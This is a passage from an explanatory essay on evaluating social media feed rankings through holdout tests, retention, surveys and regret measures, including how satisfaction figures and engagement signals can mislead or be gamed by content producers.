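Say a platform releases four changes in a year, each of which raised weekly visits by 1% in its own short test. It would expect users who got the changes to visit about 4% more than the holdout group, but the actual difference might be only 1%. Some of the gains could have come from novelty, or two changes might have attracted the same visits. If the platform also surveys both groups every month, it can see whether satisfaction rises or falls as visits increase.

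*Better Feeds* (2025), published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, is the work of an expert group from universities, industry, journalism and civil society. In a summary for American policymakers, the institute calls on platforms to run holdouts continuously, for at least 12 months, and to publish the combined results. It says an independent auditor should check them. Its summary for other countries adds that platforms should measure and disclose harm to groups at particular risk.

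Holdouts are less useful for effects that spread between users. If publishers turn to outrage because a new ranking rewards it, people in the holdout group will see angrier posts too, so the comparison will understate the harm. A platform could instead change the ranking for whole countries or language groups, but it would have far fewer of these to compare, and they would differ in many other ways.

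The company also has to decide what to measure at the end of the year. Retention is the usual choice. In Tech Policy Press' *ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, Jonathan Stray says that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it, and that ranking by engagement helps to keep them. Retention is a better guide than a single evening's viewing, but people also return from habit, and the students who would have paid to remove TikTok from their whole university kept coming back too.

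The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats retention alone as an insufficient measure. It defines long-term value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", and says any prediction of it must be based on wishes users have expressed. The institute considers settings and controls the strongest evidence. Where platforms lack these, they can look at which accounts people follow, survey a sample of users and predict the answers of the rest, or ask a small group to deliberate at length.

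The institute's preference for controls is reasonable when someone has deliberately changed a setting. An untouched setting is much weaker evidence of what users value, as Meta found when it changed the default for hiding likes. Epstein and colleagues found that posts from accounts people follow fit their values better than the posts X promotes, which supports the institute's view. But Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changes whom people follow, so the accounts they follow partly reflect earlier recommendations.

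### Signs that a measure has failed

The Knight-Georgetown Institute treats widespread regret or loss of self-control as a sign that a platform is failing its users, and suggests that outside surveys could check for both. It doesn't say how much regret is too much. Even a good feed can cause some, since the best feed in one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples still led people to watch one more video than they had meant to.

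A rise in survey scores can be misleading if more people are leaving. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and a new ranking drives away 200 of the dissatisfied ones but changes nothing for anybody else. Satisfaction in the next survey rises from 60% to 75% (600 of 800), although nobody is happier.

To avoid this mistake, the company should follow everyone it originally assigned to the new ranking, including those who left, and ask the leavers why they went. Some may have left for reasons that don't count against the feed. For example, a man who deletes the video app because he has taken up reading novels may be better off, even though the company has lost a user. Academic experiments have the same problem on a smaller scale. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 22.7% of the people who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others, so the researchers had to check that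 this difference didn't explain their results.

A rise in both complaints and survey scores is another reason to look closer. The survey may be missing the people who complain, or the ranking may work well for most users but badly for a minority. Comparing scores and complaints across groups of users would help distinguish these cases in a way that a platform-wide average would not.

A measure that worked at launch can also become less accurate. Milli and colleagues give the example of Twitter, where watching a video presumably became a weaker sign that someone valued it once videos began to play automatically. Producers can cause the same problem by begging users for whatever action the app rewards, such as sending a clip to friends.

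The team can detect this by surveying a new random sample every month and comparing the answers with the model's predictions. Suppose the model gives certain clips an 80% chance that a viewer will be glad they watched. In January, 80% of people surveyed about such clips are glad, but by June only 65% are. If the drop is largest for clips from accounts that have started begging viewers to share, producers are probably manipulating the signal. If the drop is similar for all accounts, a change in the app or in users' tastes is more likely.

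This check fails if producers learn to influence the survey as well, for example by ending each clip with a request to answer "yes" if the app asks about it. The team could then add a question about everything a user watched that evening or month, because a producer has much less influence over that answer than over an answer about one clip.
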